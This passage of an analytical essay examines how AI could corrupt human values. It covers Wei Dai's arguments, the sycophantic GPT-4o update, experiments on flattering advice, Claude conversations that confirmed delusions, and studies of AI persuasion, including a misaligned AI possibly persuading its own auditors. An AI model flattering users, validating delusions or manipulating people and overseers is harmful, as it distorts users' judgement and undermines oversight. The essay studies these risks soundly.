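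Historical cases involve much more power but are harder to interpret. Maximilien Robespierre called for the abolition of the death penalty in 1791 and helped to direct the Terror two years later. Power may have changed him or revealed what he had always been willing to do for the revolution. War and fear of conspiracies could also explain much of his conduct, and we can't observe how he would have acted if he had remained a provincial lawyer.

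There is decent evidence that dominant people are less honest and more likely to hold power, and mixed evidence that power makes people worse. We can learn little from either finding about a ruler whom nobody can remove and whose AI does whatever he asks. Experiments with a few raffle tickets at stake are a poor model of that situation, so applying these results to it means extrapolating beyond what we have observed.

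### Values that have to last

Even if a ruler starts out good and power doesn't corrupt them, their values may change over time. Ngo worries about such drift over immense periods. He asks only that values stay "broadly acceptable", rather than fixed, because he doesn't know how much change we should be willing to accept. He is confident that some values are unacceptable, such as wanting one's enemies to suffer as much as possible, but not that people will avoid drifting into them.

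A small risk becomes large over such periods. Suppose a civilisation has a 1% chance each century of sliding into terrible values from which it never recovers. Its chance of avoiding this is about 37% over ten thousand years, but only about 1 in 23,000 over a hundred thousand. To have a 90% chance of avoiding it for a million years, the civilisation would need to reduce the risk to about 1 in 95,000 per century. The calculation assumes the risk stays constant, although AI might reduce it. No known institution has existed long enough to show that it can meet such a standard.

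Ngo also mentions an argument by Alex Zhu that keeping one person's values coherent is roughly the same problem as keeping a civilisation's values coherent, since a person and a civilisation both consist of parts with goals that often differ. If Zhu is right, replacing a ruler with a council doesn't avoid the problem.

Preventing all change in values would also be a mistake. Marie Stopes, a campaigner for birth control whom readers of *The Guardian* voted Woman of the Millennium, was also a eugenicist who wanted to stop people she considered unfit from having children. If an AI had permanently fixed the values of progressive Britain in her day, it might have preserved her eugenics along with her feminism. To encourage good changes in values and prevent bad ones, we need to know what causes values to change.

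### Morality as a status game

In 2021 Dai argued that many alignment researchers wrongly imagine that people suspect they are confused about morality and want to reason their way to something better. He thought this was true of moral philosophers and the researchers themselves, but of few other people. He thought *The Status Game*, a book by the journalist Will Storr, described everyone else better.

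Storr describes morality as a game in which people earn status by displaying virtue. Evolution gave them only vague instructions, such as to appear virtuous and to favour their own group, and each culture fills in the details differently. The rules feel like facts to the players. Storr cites a study in which people found it easier to believe that God could change the laws of physics than moral truths. He also quotes Arthur Koestler, who felt that every question now had an answer when he joined the Communist Party in 1931.

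Status games can do a lot of good. Billionaires, for example, pay for libraries partly to gain admiration. Dai worries about what the players would ask a powerful AI to do. They might ask it to make them more moral when part of what they want is fewer doubts about what they already believe, and an aligned AI would try to help. For this reason, part of Dai is more scared of many futures in which alignment succeeds than of one in which an AI wipes out life to make paperclips. He later explained that he meant the selfish part of him and the part that leans towards caring only about suffering.

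Some of Storr's evidence is thin. He reports that only 31 of 11,672 organ donations in an American study were anonymous, but a person who gives a kidney to a sister can't easily do so anonymously. A forum reader complained more generally that writers on LessWrong treat "status" as a magic word that can explain anything. Storr's theory would be more convincing if it could predict which moral beliefs will spread.

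One alignment researcher agreed with Dai that nearly everyone plays status games, but thought the games mostly affect the values people claim to have. On this view, people's real values are largely genetic and fixed, and usually include some concern for others. An AI that learned these real values could at least build each person a private utopia. The researcher admitted that somebody might fill their utopia with low-status people to dominate, but still thought this much better than extinction.

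Dai pointed out that people's concern for others hasn't stopped them committing atrocities in the name of morality. He accepted that his own community plays status games too, and wondered what would happen to moral philosophy once everyone used AI advisers to play them. He also guessed that the private utopias would be about midway between extinction and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. If the best future were ten billion times as good as a barely worthwhile one, the midpoint would be a hundred thousand times as good, or only 0.001% of the best. The researcher replied that few people, if any, are utilitarians who would judge the future this way. The two also disagree about whether people's real values differ from the ones they profess, and neither offered much evidence.

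### Whether reflection leads to the same place

Differences in people's starting values would matter less if careful reflection led everyone to similar conclusions. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to the same end, such as all the points inside a bowl from which a marble rolls to the bottom. In 2022 Dai asked whether there is a broad basin of attraction around human values.

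Dai's question was a response to Christiano's argument for corrigible AI. An AI that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly still knows that the overseer would like it to know them better. It therefore helps to correct its own errors, so there is a broad basin of slightly wrong starting points that lead to the same good result. Dai noticed that overseers may also be wrong about their own values. If so, the overseer and the AI both start in the wrong place, and they will recover only if human values have a broad basin too. But such a basin would also help an AI that tries to learn human values directly, which weakens Christiano's case for preferring corrigibility.

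Some of the errors Dai lists affect how people change their minds. People might have no interest in arguments against their beliefs, reward certainty with status, or choose advisers who agree with them. In the long run, these habits can matter more than how wrong someone was to begin with. Suppose we could measure a person's error as the distance between their values and the ones ideal reflection would lead them to. If each round of reflection removes a fifth of the error, about 1% remains after twenty rounds, but if each round adds a tenth, the error grows almost sevenfold over the same period.

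*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* discusses the observation that an AI designed to learn human values will converge on them if it starts close enough. The paper defines full alignment as making decisions that we would agree with if we were fully informed and thinking clearly. Dai asks whether only one set of values fits this definition. If the same person could reflect carefully twice and reach different conclusions, an AI could converge perfectly on either one.

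Another reader thought that someone's "true values" have no clear meaning without a basin. This reader proposed having people complete surveys, attend a retreat for moral reflection, and then check whether their conclusions are related to their earlier answers. The experiment would provide some evidence about the effects of weeks of reflection, but not centuries of it.

Some people may start with values that would not lead to good ones even after careful reflection. Althaus's *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* singles out malevolence and ideological fanaticism. A sadist might reflect carefully and only become clearer about wanting others to suffer, while a fanatic who thinks doubt is a sin has a reason not to reflect at all.

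Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, raise a broader doubt about whether AI should be aligned with human preferences at all. They mention sociopaths and sadists, but evolutionary debunking arguments apply to everybody. Our moral instincts evolved because they helped our ancestors leave descendants, which doesn't guarantee that those instincts are right. If there are moral truths, all of humanity could agree on moral questions and still be mistaken.

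Some of the replies to Dai were more hopeful. One researcher guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. People with sound general principles of thinking could then correct bad initial views on particular issues, partly by noticing which principles work in practice. Dai asked how likely humanity was to be careful enough, given his "generous" estimate that the equivalent of three people worked on the question full-time. Another researcher thought corrigible AI was meant to stop bad values from becoming permanent. Dai replied that overseers with bad attitudes to changing their minds could still make bad values permanent, for example by telling a perfectly corrigible AI to block every message from a critic.

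### How far the comparison with machines holds

These worries rest partly on the claim that people fail in unfamiliar situations in much the same way as machine-learning systems do. Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it seems. He expected people's quick moral intuitions to be horribly wrong outside present-day environments, but people can also reason explicitly and notice what they don't know. Explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas an image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to the ones it learned from.

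Dai replied that explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right answers, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, but perhaps only for the small fraction of people who are especially good at it. Until then, reasoning can often be wrong. Instinct and reasoning can check each other, but wishful thinking may mislead both in the same direction, and Dai doubted that this check would withstand an AI searching for its weak points. Shah agreed, on balance, that extremely persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist. He noted that images that fool one neural network tend to fool others with different designs, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help.

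Explicit reasoning has succeeded in science and engineering, but it is unclear whether it would also succeed in ethics, partly because ethical mistakes can be harder to detect. Engineers learn that they were wrong when a rocket explodes, while someone who deletes creatures that should have been kept may never realize the mistake.

Christiano asked what the analogy between people and machines adds to the fact that people behave badly in some situations. He agreed that they do, but thought the details of the problem and the available solutions were quite different for people and machines. For example, engineers can retrain a classifier on thousands of images that fooled it, but nobody can do this with a head of state. Dai answered that the analogy had greatly lowered his trust in people outside familiar situations. They still disagreed about how important and tractable the problem is compared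 with others, but Christiano described this disagreement as mild and quantitative.

The reader who asked how values could be wrong by their own standard also objected that every basic value is arbitrary, because nothing deeper justifies it. It was therefore unclear to the reader why arbitrary judgements about alien situations should count as errors. Dai replied that some values seem more arbitrary than others. He gave more weight to values that people learn as children about familiar situations, or can support with deep philosophical arguments, than to a value that exists because a cosmic ray hit somebody's brain. He thought random judgements about alien situations were more like the cosmic-ray value. Dai's ranking matches most people's intuitions, but it is itself a value judgement that the person hit by the cosmic ray might not share.

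Dai hopes philosophy can provide a better standard, but he writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that solving metaphilosophy (understanding how philosophical reasoning works) may take at least several decades.

We might identify the situations in which our values fail, but only when it is too late. An addict may recognise the mistake years afterwards, and a society may recognise one after the people it harmed are dead. A different reader overlooked this possibility in arguing that the problem is hopeless if we can never identify such situations, and that we are already immune if we can.

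Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, raised the opposite objection to Shah's. He considered reflection dangerous and thought that instincts were the safety check. His example was someone whose grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, but whose instinct is that killing so many people is wrong. Dai agreed that reflection goes wrong fairly often, but saw no alternative to learning to do it better, because instinct has so little basis in cases like the computer game. He later added that instinct and reflection should act as safety checks on each other.

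Slepnev and Dai could both be right about their own examples. Mass killing is a familiar evil, and instincts against it have a far better record than theories in favour of it. A sensible rule might be to let instinct overrule theory in familiar situations and to rely more on reflection in new ones. But people who want to justify an atrocity usually claim that the situation is new, perhaps saying that the times are exceptional or that the victims are not really people. We can reject that last claim about human victims, but in the game the player doesn't know whether the creatures count as people.

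## How AI meant to help can distort its users' judgement

An AI built to help people has to learn what they want, and it usually learns this from what they approve of. The AI proposes some options, people choose the ones that appeal to them, and the AI or its developer then favours options of that kind. This loop can run within a single conversation, when a chatbot gives the answer its user will probably like best, or over months, when a company trains a new version on users' ratings. Because people approve of what seems good to them, the loop can favour options that only seem good as well as ones that are good, even if nobody intends to manipulate anyone.

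### What selection for approval finds

Suppose someone asks an AI to plan their retirement, and it produces 1,000 plans. Each plan has a true value V, which is how good the person would think it after careful reflection. The person misjudges each plan by some error E and picks the one with the highest V + E. Assume that V and E are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) centered on zero, and that V has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.

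The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so someone who never misjudged a plan would on average choose one worth about 3.2. If E also has a standard deviation of 1, V + E has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The winning plan's expected appeal is then 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Value and error have equal variance, so on average each accounts for half of this appeal, and the plan is worth about 2.3. If E has a standard deviation of 3, error accounts for nine tenths of the appeal, because its variance is nine times that of value.

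| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's expected appeal | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

The person with the worst judgement gets the worst plan and is the most pleased with it. Generating more plans helps only a little. If this person's AI came up with a million plans instead of 1,000, the chosen plan's appeal would rise from 10.3 to about 15.4, but its true value would rise only from 1.0 to about 1.5.

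If errors in judging plans are normally distributed, choosing the most appealing plan is still better than choosing at random. It may not be if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than a bell curve implies. A person might judge most plans roughly right but have a weakness for gambling, and an AI that searches widely enough will find that weakness. Suppose one plan in ten is overrated by more than 10, one in a hundred by more than 100, and one in a thousand by more than 1,000. Among 1,000 plans, the largest error will typically be around 1,000 and the next largest about half that. The plans' true values differ by only about 6.5 from best to worst, so the plan with the largest error is almost always chosen. Its expected true value is close to zero, the same as for a random plan.

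*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on when failures like this are likely in AI trained on human feedback. Its own results show how an AI can do worse than a random choice. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches, which allow four settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. The AI agrees with people about the first three but values the crash at 1. Although it is right about three of the four settings, it will crash the trains if it optimises hard enough.

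This model describes an AI with mistaken values, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI that has no values of its own and ranks options by a person's mistaken approval. People sometimes approve of things that are harmful for the same reason they are appealing, such as a game that people can't stop playing, though nobody would approve of a train crash. The model proves that one mistake can be enough to cause disaster, but it doesn't show how often a mistake will occur where it does the most harm.

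Independent advice would help the person with the retirement plans. If nine advisers made independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 3, the error in their average opinion would have a standard deviation of only 1, and the expected true value of the chosen plan would go back up to 2.3. But nine friends who had all asked the same chatbot would probably share some of its errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

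### Whether algorithms can find human weaknesses

The example assumes that an AI can find the options people overrate. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan showed in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020) that algorithms can do this in some simple tasks without being told about human psychology. They trained a neural network to predict how people would act in a task. They then trained a second algorithm to steer these simulated people towards a target, and tested it on real people.

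In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if they had earned a reward. Before each choice, an algorithm decided which squares would carry a reward, with the goal of making people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't give the target more. Instead, it learned to place the other square's rewards where the person was unlikely to choose that square. The 157 participants picked the target 70% of the time.

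Another task asked people to press a key when they saw a common symbol and to hold back when they saw a rare one. The algorithm controlled only when the rare symbols appeared, and it received no information about people's responses. Even so, the 139 participants who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the symbols came in random order.

The last task was an investment game. In each of ten rounds, the participant could hand over some money, which the experimenters tripled, and the algorithm decided how much to give back. When its goal was to make as much money as possible, it repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut its repayments, and repaid nothing in the final round. The same method can also serve good ends, since a version with the goal of equal earnings reduced the gap between the players.

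Dezfouli and colleagues set out to steer people, and their participants played for about a cent per reward in tasks where the algorithm controlled almost everything. This is very different from an AI talking someone into a bad life choice. But the algorithm learned its tactics by practising on a model of human behaviour, and chatbot developers also train their systems using models that predict what people will approve of. A chatbot could learn to exploit people in this way even if its developer only wanted it to please them.

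People are harder to fool than machines in at least some ways, though the evidence here is only about vision. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that the small changes to photographs that confuse image classifiers also influence people's answers, but far less.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

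OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the new version did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers'.

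Users' ratings influenced the model's training, and users' reactions then influenced the decision to release it. The second step was a poor check on the first because both largely measured users' approval. If people overrate agreement, a more agreeable model will do well in both.

It is harder to say how much the ratings mattered on their own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and wrote that several changes that each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI would have had to train the same model with and without the ratings to isolate their effect, and its account includes no such comparison.

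Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted it to have. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, so the update was misaligned with its developer's intentions. But human weaknesses mattered too, because users liked agreement and managers trusted encouraging numbers over the doubts of people who had spent time with the model.

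OpenAI also corrected its mistake quickly, helped by user feedback, which became more useful once employees read it with sycophancy in mind. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems like this block a release. However, the account doesn't cover how much sycophancy remained in the version OpenAI restored.

### Experiments with sycophantic advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to sycophantic or critical advice to test directly whether flattery changes what they think, which one bad update doesn't show.

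They first measured sycophancy in 11 leading models, using more than 11,000 prompts. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Some of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts where readers had decided the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human rate was 0% only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict.

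The Decoder describes one of these cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. The top-rated human reply explained that there were no bins because visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

Three experiments then measured the effects of such answers. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, participants spent eight turns chatting with an AI about a real conflict of their own. Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

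| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling right | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with advice in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined dispute, with advice supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Own dispute, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

Participants were randomly assigned to receive sycophantic or critical advice, so the advice very likely caused these differences between the two groups. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice.

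The smallest effects came from the experiment closest to real life. They may also overstate the harm. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as agreement, and they had no neutral group, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the critical AI making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. In the live chats, nobody outside the dispute had judged who was in the wrong, so some participants who felt more right may have been right. All participants were in the United States, and the experiments measured the effect of a single interaction.

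Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI more, and said they were more likely to come back to it. Training on such ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to apologise.

Participants who thought the advice came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought it came from a person, but it influenced them just as much. Making the AI sound less friendly did not reduce its influence either. Sycophantic answers mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, which may partly explain their effects. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as fair or objective, and it had more influence on those who thought it was objective.

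### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations and summarise groups of them.

The researchers looked for three ways a conversation might harm a user. It could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. In most cases they could only measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone does afterwards.

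Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In the cases of distorted belief, Claude agreed with what the user already believed much more often than it made things up, which was rare. After Claude agreed, the user built further on the belief.

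Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. About one in 2,100 showed a user adopting a distorted belief, and most of these users still held it. About one in 5,600 showed a user acting against their own values. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then came back to say they regretted it and that the message had not sounded like them.

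The researchers found no confirmed cases of an AI replacing someone's value judgements, the harm closest to Dai's value corruption. But their method was very unlikely to find any, because they confirmed a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, and people who adopt new values usually see them as their own.

In a separate dataset of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than usual, which fits the results of Cheng and colleagues. Such conversations also became more common in this dataset between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. The models may have become worse, different users may have started leaving ratings, or people may have begun to trust AI with more personal matters.

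More than 95% of the AI's classifications fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a case the AI rated "moderate" could easily have been "mild".

### Delusions and cause

The most alarming conversations involved delusions. Some users believed that relatives, employers or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, and others believed they were prophets or gods. Claude sometimes confirmed these beliefs in capital letters. Users often asked whether they were crazy, took Claude's reassurance as proof, and came back with a more elaborate story. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had acted on distorted beliefs, for instance by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Some of them had lost money or risked legal trouble.

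These transcripts show an AI agreeing with delusions, but they cannot show that it caused them. Someone who is becoming ill may turn to a chatbot because friends have stopped listening. The chatbot's agreement may then worsen the illness, or the illness might have worsened anyway. Sharma and colleagues found more signs of actual harm among users who were vulnerable or strongly attached to the AI, but these users too might have come to harm without it.

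They also cite work by Østergaard and colleagues (2025) that links long conversations with chatbots to delusional beliefs and later harm. Individual cases like these can justify investigating a problem, but they can't establish how common it is. Suppose one person in 4,000 develops psychosis each year. Among the 800 million people who use ChatGPT each week, that would be about 200,000 cases even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of those people would have discussed their delusions with it.

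To find out whether chatbots cause delusions, we would need to compare otherwise similar people who use more and less agreeable AI. Sudden changes to a model could help, because users don't choose when they happen. If signs of delusion became more common among a chatbot's existing users after a lasting update made it more agreeable, that would be much better evidence than a collection of transcripts. Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that agreeable AI changes people's views of their own quarrels, such as whether a friend owes them an apology, but those views are very different from delusions such as believing that the government is following you.

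### Asking or guessing

Developers can try to train an AI to flatter people less. Even if they succeeded, the AI would still face the dilemma raised by the computer game, because it may not know how to ask people about an unfamiliar choice without changing their answer.

When an AI asks a user about a choice unlike any he has faced before, the wording of the question may create his opinion instead of revealing it. Suppose a new treatment can restore the mind of a woman with dementia, but only as it was when she was thirty, before her son was born. An AI helping the son decide could ask whether he wants his mother to be well again, or it could ask whether he wants to replace her with a young woman who has never met him. Both descriptions are accurate, but he may form his opinion from whichever one he hears and then defend it for the rest of his life.

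Doctors face a milder version of this problem when they choose whether to tell a patient the odds of survival or the odds of death. A very capable AI would face a worse one, because it might be able to predict how the son will answer each version of the question, in which case its choice of wording would determine his answer.

The AI could ask the question in twenty different ways and check whether the answers agree. This would help if the son has a settled view that some wordings obscure. If he doesn't, hearing twenty versions of the question will change him too, and the AI still has to choose which versions to use and in what order.

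The AI could avoid the problem by not asking him, but then it would have to guess, which replaces his judgement with its own. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI doing this risks disempowering people even if its intentions are good. The AI could also do nothing, but his mother would get worse in the meantime.

Sharma and colleagues recommend that AI help people clarify their own values instead of giving verdicts. This is a good approach when someone is deciding whether to leave a partner, since they probably already have some idea of what they want from a relationship. When someone has no relevant values yet, it is less obvious what the AI could help them clarify.

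### Whether a wiser AI would avoid the problem

One reader of Dai's post on value corruption thought that a good enough AI would solve this problem by itself. The reader argued that if Dai believes corrupting people's values is wrong, an AI aligned with him would believe so too and would not do it deliberately. It should not do it by accident either, because a superintelligent AI would be much smarter than Dai and would surely notice a danger that he had noticed.

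In the retirement example, this would mean the AI could estimate V separately from E. It would then recommend the best plan, even if another looked better to the user. An AI that understood people this well would be safer than one that only predicted their approval.

Dai replied that other people may not think of the danger or may care about it less than he does. Under some approaches to alignment, their AI would care only as much as they do. An AI that understands people will prevent their corruption only if it also has a reason to. For example, someone might ask for the most absorbing game possible and tell the AI not to warn them about it. The AI could understand exactly what the game would do to them and build it anyway because they asked for it.

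Dai wasn't sure that he himself would be safe, even with an aligned AI that shared his concern, because new technology could keep creating choices that neither he nor his AI would know how to judge.

The reader also suggested that if other people and their AIs don't care about value corruption, the problem is just AI misaligned with Dai's values. Dai thought their not caring was probably a mistake, so helping their AIs prevent or correct it would benefit everyone. But an AI that persuades people to worry about value corruption is also changing their values. Most of us would welcome this change, but a cult's AI could use the same justification for correcting people who don't worry enough about sin.

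OpenAI's experience gives some support to Dai's side. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had written guidelines against it, but knowing about the danger didn't stop it from releasing the update. A superintelligent AI might do better than a busy company, but that would still depend on what its developers had trained it to care about.

### From present harms to existential risk

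None of the harms so far comes close to an existential catastrophe. People who refuse to apologise after a quarrel can change their minds later, and even a severe delusion usually ruins a few lives at most. To cause an existential catastrophe, distorted judgement would have to affect most people, or the people who make the most important decisions, and last long enough for somebody to make an irreversible choice.

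Sharma and colleagues argue for part of this. They build on the idea of gradual disempowerment from Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in which AI slowly displaces people from the economy and culture until they can no longer steer either. Sharma and colleagues expect an earlier stage, when people working with AI compete against people working without it. For example, a newspaper whose editors let an AI choose the stories might outsell its rivals as a result. The rivals would then either copy its methods or go out of business. If the AI's choices didn't reflect what the editors care about, public debate would drift away from what anyone values, while human editors still appeared to be in charge.

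This could happen, but the Claude conversations provide no evidence about how well people compete when they use AI, or about whether their work expresses different values. Sharma and colleagues also argue that small distortions build up over a lifetime, because people who act on false beliefs end up in situations that reflect those beliefs. Their evidence comes from single conversations, so it can't confirm this either.

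The number of users is better documented, and it could make small distortions matter more. Many of the mistakes people make independently cancel out, but when millions of people consult the same few models, they can all be pushed in the same direction. Sharma and colleagues note that members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI to help write their speeches, so politicians may be getting the same flattering advice as everyone else. A shared influence isn't necessarily harmful, though, and nobody has shown that it has changed a major political decision.

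As AI improves, it can search more options and may find ones that people overrate far more than anything they have seen before. It may also get better at telling what is good for people from what merely appeals to them. If Dai is right that AI can learn to manipulate people more easily than it can learn to protect them, its ability to find overrated options will probably grow faster. This argument is reasonable, but it is still a prediction, and GPT-4o supports it only weakly because OpenAI caught the problem within days.

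OpenAI noticed the flattery partly because it was obvious and many users disliked it. Problems with the leaders' virtual world would be harder to notice. Its inhabitants would give it top ratings and come back every day, so it would have passed the user trials that persuaded OpenAI to release its update. After a generation, there might be nobody living outside the virtual world to object to it.

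## Deliberate manipulation of people with AI

The leaders who built the virtual world meant well, but someone could also build one to trap people. Dai's second problem is that people and AIs may try to change what others believe or value. He expects a world with many capable AIs, some misaligned and some aligned with different owners. Each owner can gain by shifting other people's values to suit their own interests, even if those people lose more than the owner gains.

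Suppose a company wants to dig a mine in a valley where 10,000 people live. The mine would earn the company $50 million and cost each resident $20,000, or $200 million in total. Residents who understood this would refuse. But if the company spends $1 million on an AI that persuades them their love of the valley is childish, the company gains $49 million, and it and the residents together are about $150 million worse off.

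The company's AI is aligned, because it does what the company intends. A misaligned AI could use the same skills for its own purposes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) warns that such an AI might influence the people who audit it. Both attacks work because the targets can come to accept something they would reject on reflection. Better alignment would stop the misaligned AI from trying, but it would make the company's AI more useful to the company.

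### Why manipulation may be easier to learn than defence

An AI can learn by trial and error to manipulate people because success is easy to measure. For example, a company that wants support for a mine can ask residents what they think of it, let the AI talk to them, and ask again. The company can then keep whichever arguments raised support.

A defensive AI would need a similar signal, but someone would first have to label which messages were manipulative. An honest geologist's report and a cynical advertisement can change a resident's mind in ways that look the same to an observer. We could call a message manipulative if residents would reject its influence after careful reflection, but nobody can observe whether they would.

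Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested the attacker's side of this argument in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-source chatbots more persuasive by 2.3 percentage points on average. A small chatbot's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less. Dai was right that developers can optimise for persuasion directly, but this simple method didn't find arguments that most people couldn't resist.

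Defenders can usefully measure whether a message's factual claims are true, but a chatbot can also mislead people with true statements. It might mention that a government once experimented on its citizens in secret, and let the user conclude that the government is doing so now. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI argue for conspiracy theories. Even the most accurate quarter of these conversations raised belief by 5 to 12 points out of 100.

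Fact-checking helps even less when the manipulation targets someone's values. If the company's AI tells residents that they should care more about jobs than about the valley, there is no factual claim to check.

### Why certainty may be an advantage

Dai also thinks that people with simple, fixed values have an advantage over people with complex values and moral doubts. People who see no need for further moral development can tell their AI to block any message that might change their values, while people who are still unsure have to keep listening, because the next argument may correct a mistake. Those who are unsure could cut off all contact, even with friends who might be unknowingly repeating what an AI told them, but then they would also stop learning.

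Suppose half of a society joins a sect that blocks outside arguments, while the other half stays open to them. If the sect converts 2% of the remaining open-minded people each year and loses no members, the open-minded group halves in about 34 years and shrinks by 87% in a century. The sect's values spread whether or not they are good. This result depends mostly on assuming that nobody leaves. Real sects lose members, and a group that shuts out criticism may also miss useful information. But an AI filter could reduce both problems by letting through engineering advice and blocking moral objections.

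One reader asked Dai why he worried about this in particular, when competing AIs could also do harm in other ways, such as arms races. Dai replied that AIs might settle many conflicts by cooperating or by merging into one system. The terms of a merger would probably reflect how powerful each side was beforehand, and he expected people with doubts to enter one in a weaker position.

Dai wrote that he might himself be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, such as those who want only to maximise the glory of their god, especially if they were trying to manipulate him. This is understandable, but those people could use the same reasoning to justify manipulating him.

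There is some evidence that open-minded people are easier to influence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) revisited an experiment in which AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Participants who later described themselves as more open to evidence moved more, by about 3.7 points per standard deviation. But people one standard deviation below average still moved by about 12 points, so being closed-minded gave them little protection once they were talking to the AI. In this case, being influenced also made the open-minded participants more accurate. The experiment didn't test the advantage Dai describes, which depends on refusing to listen at all, because everyone in it had agreed to talk.

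### How persuasive AI is

Hackenburg and Tappin's team ran three experiments in 2024 and 2025 with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues in total. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinions by about 9 points compared with a control group. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points, or 26 if they initially disagreed. For one model, the team measured opinions again a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of its effect remained.

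Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Giving people plenty of facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy, including telling stories and appealing to their moral values. Larger models were more persuasive, but differences in later training mattered more than size.

The 2026 experiments compared AI models with human persuaders over 18,978 text conversations. Both argued for positions on ten British policy issues or, in the final experiment, asked for donations. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The best performers could win £1,000.

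| Persuader | Change in opinion compared with a control conversation |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13 to 14 points |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

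The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The advantage might therefore be smaller in speech, where 294 words take about two minutes to say. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, which may have slowed the human persuaders.

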